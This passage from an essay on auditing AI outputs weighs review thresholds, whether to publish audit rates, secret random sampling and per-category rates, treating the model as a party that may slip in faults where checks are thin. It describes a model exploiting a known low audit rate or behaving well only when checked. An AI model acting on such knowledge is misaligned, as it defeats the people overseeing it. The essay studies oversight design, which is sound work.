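A designer who weights the worst case four times as heavily as the best would therefore use the AI only in the first group. But the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the ratio approaches its limit.

For a review team, treating a patient corresponds to releasing an output unread. A cap on how many outputs the model may release limits the total damage, but it doesn't improve the odds if the model can tell exactly which outputs are faulty. Unequal costs move the decision threshold. In the earlier example, where a miss cost 100 and a false alarm 5, the threshold was a fault probability of 4.8%. Human review also saved the most at that probability, so people may be most useful in the cases where the model's discretion is least risky. Fudenberg and Liang don't include human review as a third option, so their theory doesn't settle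 whether to use the model's discretion or human review in those cases.

Their input restrictions may also be hard to apply to outputs such as code. A designer would have to guarantee that nothing the model sees lets it identify likely faults too accurately, yet a model usually needs to understand the code to do its work. The theory also covers only a single decision, so the designer can't learn from earlier outcomes, and it leaves out partly aligned models.

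### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

The case for publishing a review rule is that a model can respond only to checks it expects. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector tells the inspected party its procedures in advance. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then complies, even though the inspections may produce false alarms. Publishing the rule also lets customers and regulators check that the team is doing the audits it promised, which makes it harder for the team to skip them when it is busy.

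However, publishing a weak rule could do harm. If L is 9g and reviewers catch half the faults they read, the team needs to check 20% of passed outputs. Announcing that it checks 3.7% would show the model that it can expect to gain from faults. Keeping the rate secret might work better as long as the model overestimated it.

A team can't count on the review rule staying hidden from the model. The rule may appear in documents the model reads, and training on review outcomes can shape the model's behaviour around the rule even if nobody publishes it. Kim and colleagues recommend designing audits as if an attacker could observe the policy, because a policy that still works after a partial leak should also work against a less informed opponent.

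The team can publish the probabilities and still keep secret which outputs it will check. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports to a regulator in 12 rounds, four of which the regulator audits. When the company knew the audit dates, it reported honestly in those four rounds and exaggerated in the other eight, so the regulator never saw a discrepancy. When the regulator drew the dates at random and kept them private, the company lost this advantage. If it still exaggerated in eight rounds, the chance that all four audits would fall in the honest rounds was 1 in 495. The simulation used invented data and fixed reporting strategies, so it shows how keeping the dates secret helps but not how real companies would respond.

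This kind of secrecy is easier when the team reviews finished outputs. It can choose its sample after the model has done the work, so the model has no selection to detect in advance, whereas Munich's fare dodgers could recognise inspectors. This doesn't work for actions such as deleting files, which people have to check beforehand.

Deciding whether to publish different rates for different kinds of output is harder. In the example with L = 99, the team could safely announce that it checks 9.6% of security changes and 2% of other passed outputs, because the model wouldn't gain from introducing a fault in either group. If the team's budget allowed only half those rates, the announcement would show the model where it could gain most from a fault. The team might then do better to publish only a minimum rate for all outputs and keep the higher rates private, although outsiders could then verify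 less of what it does.
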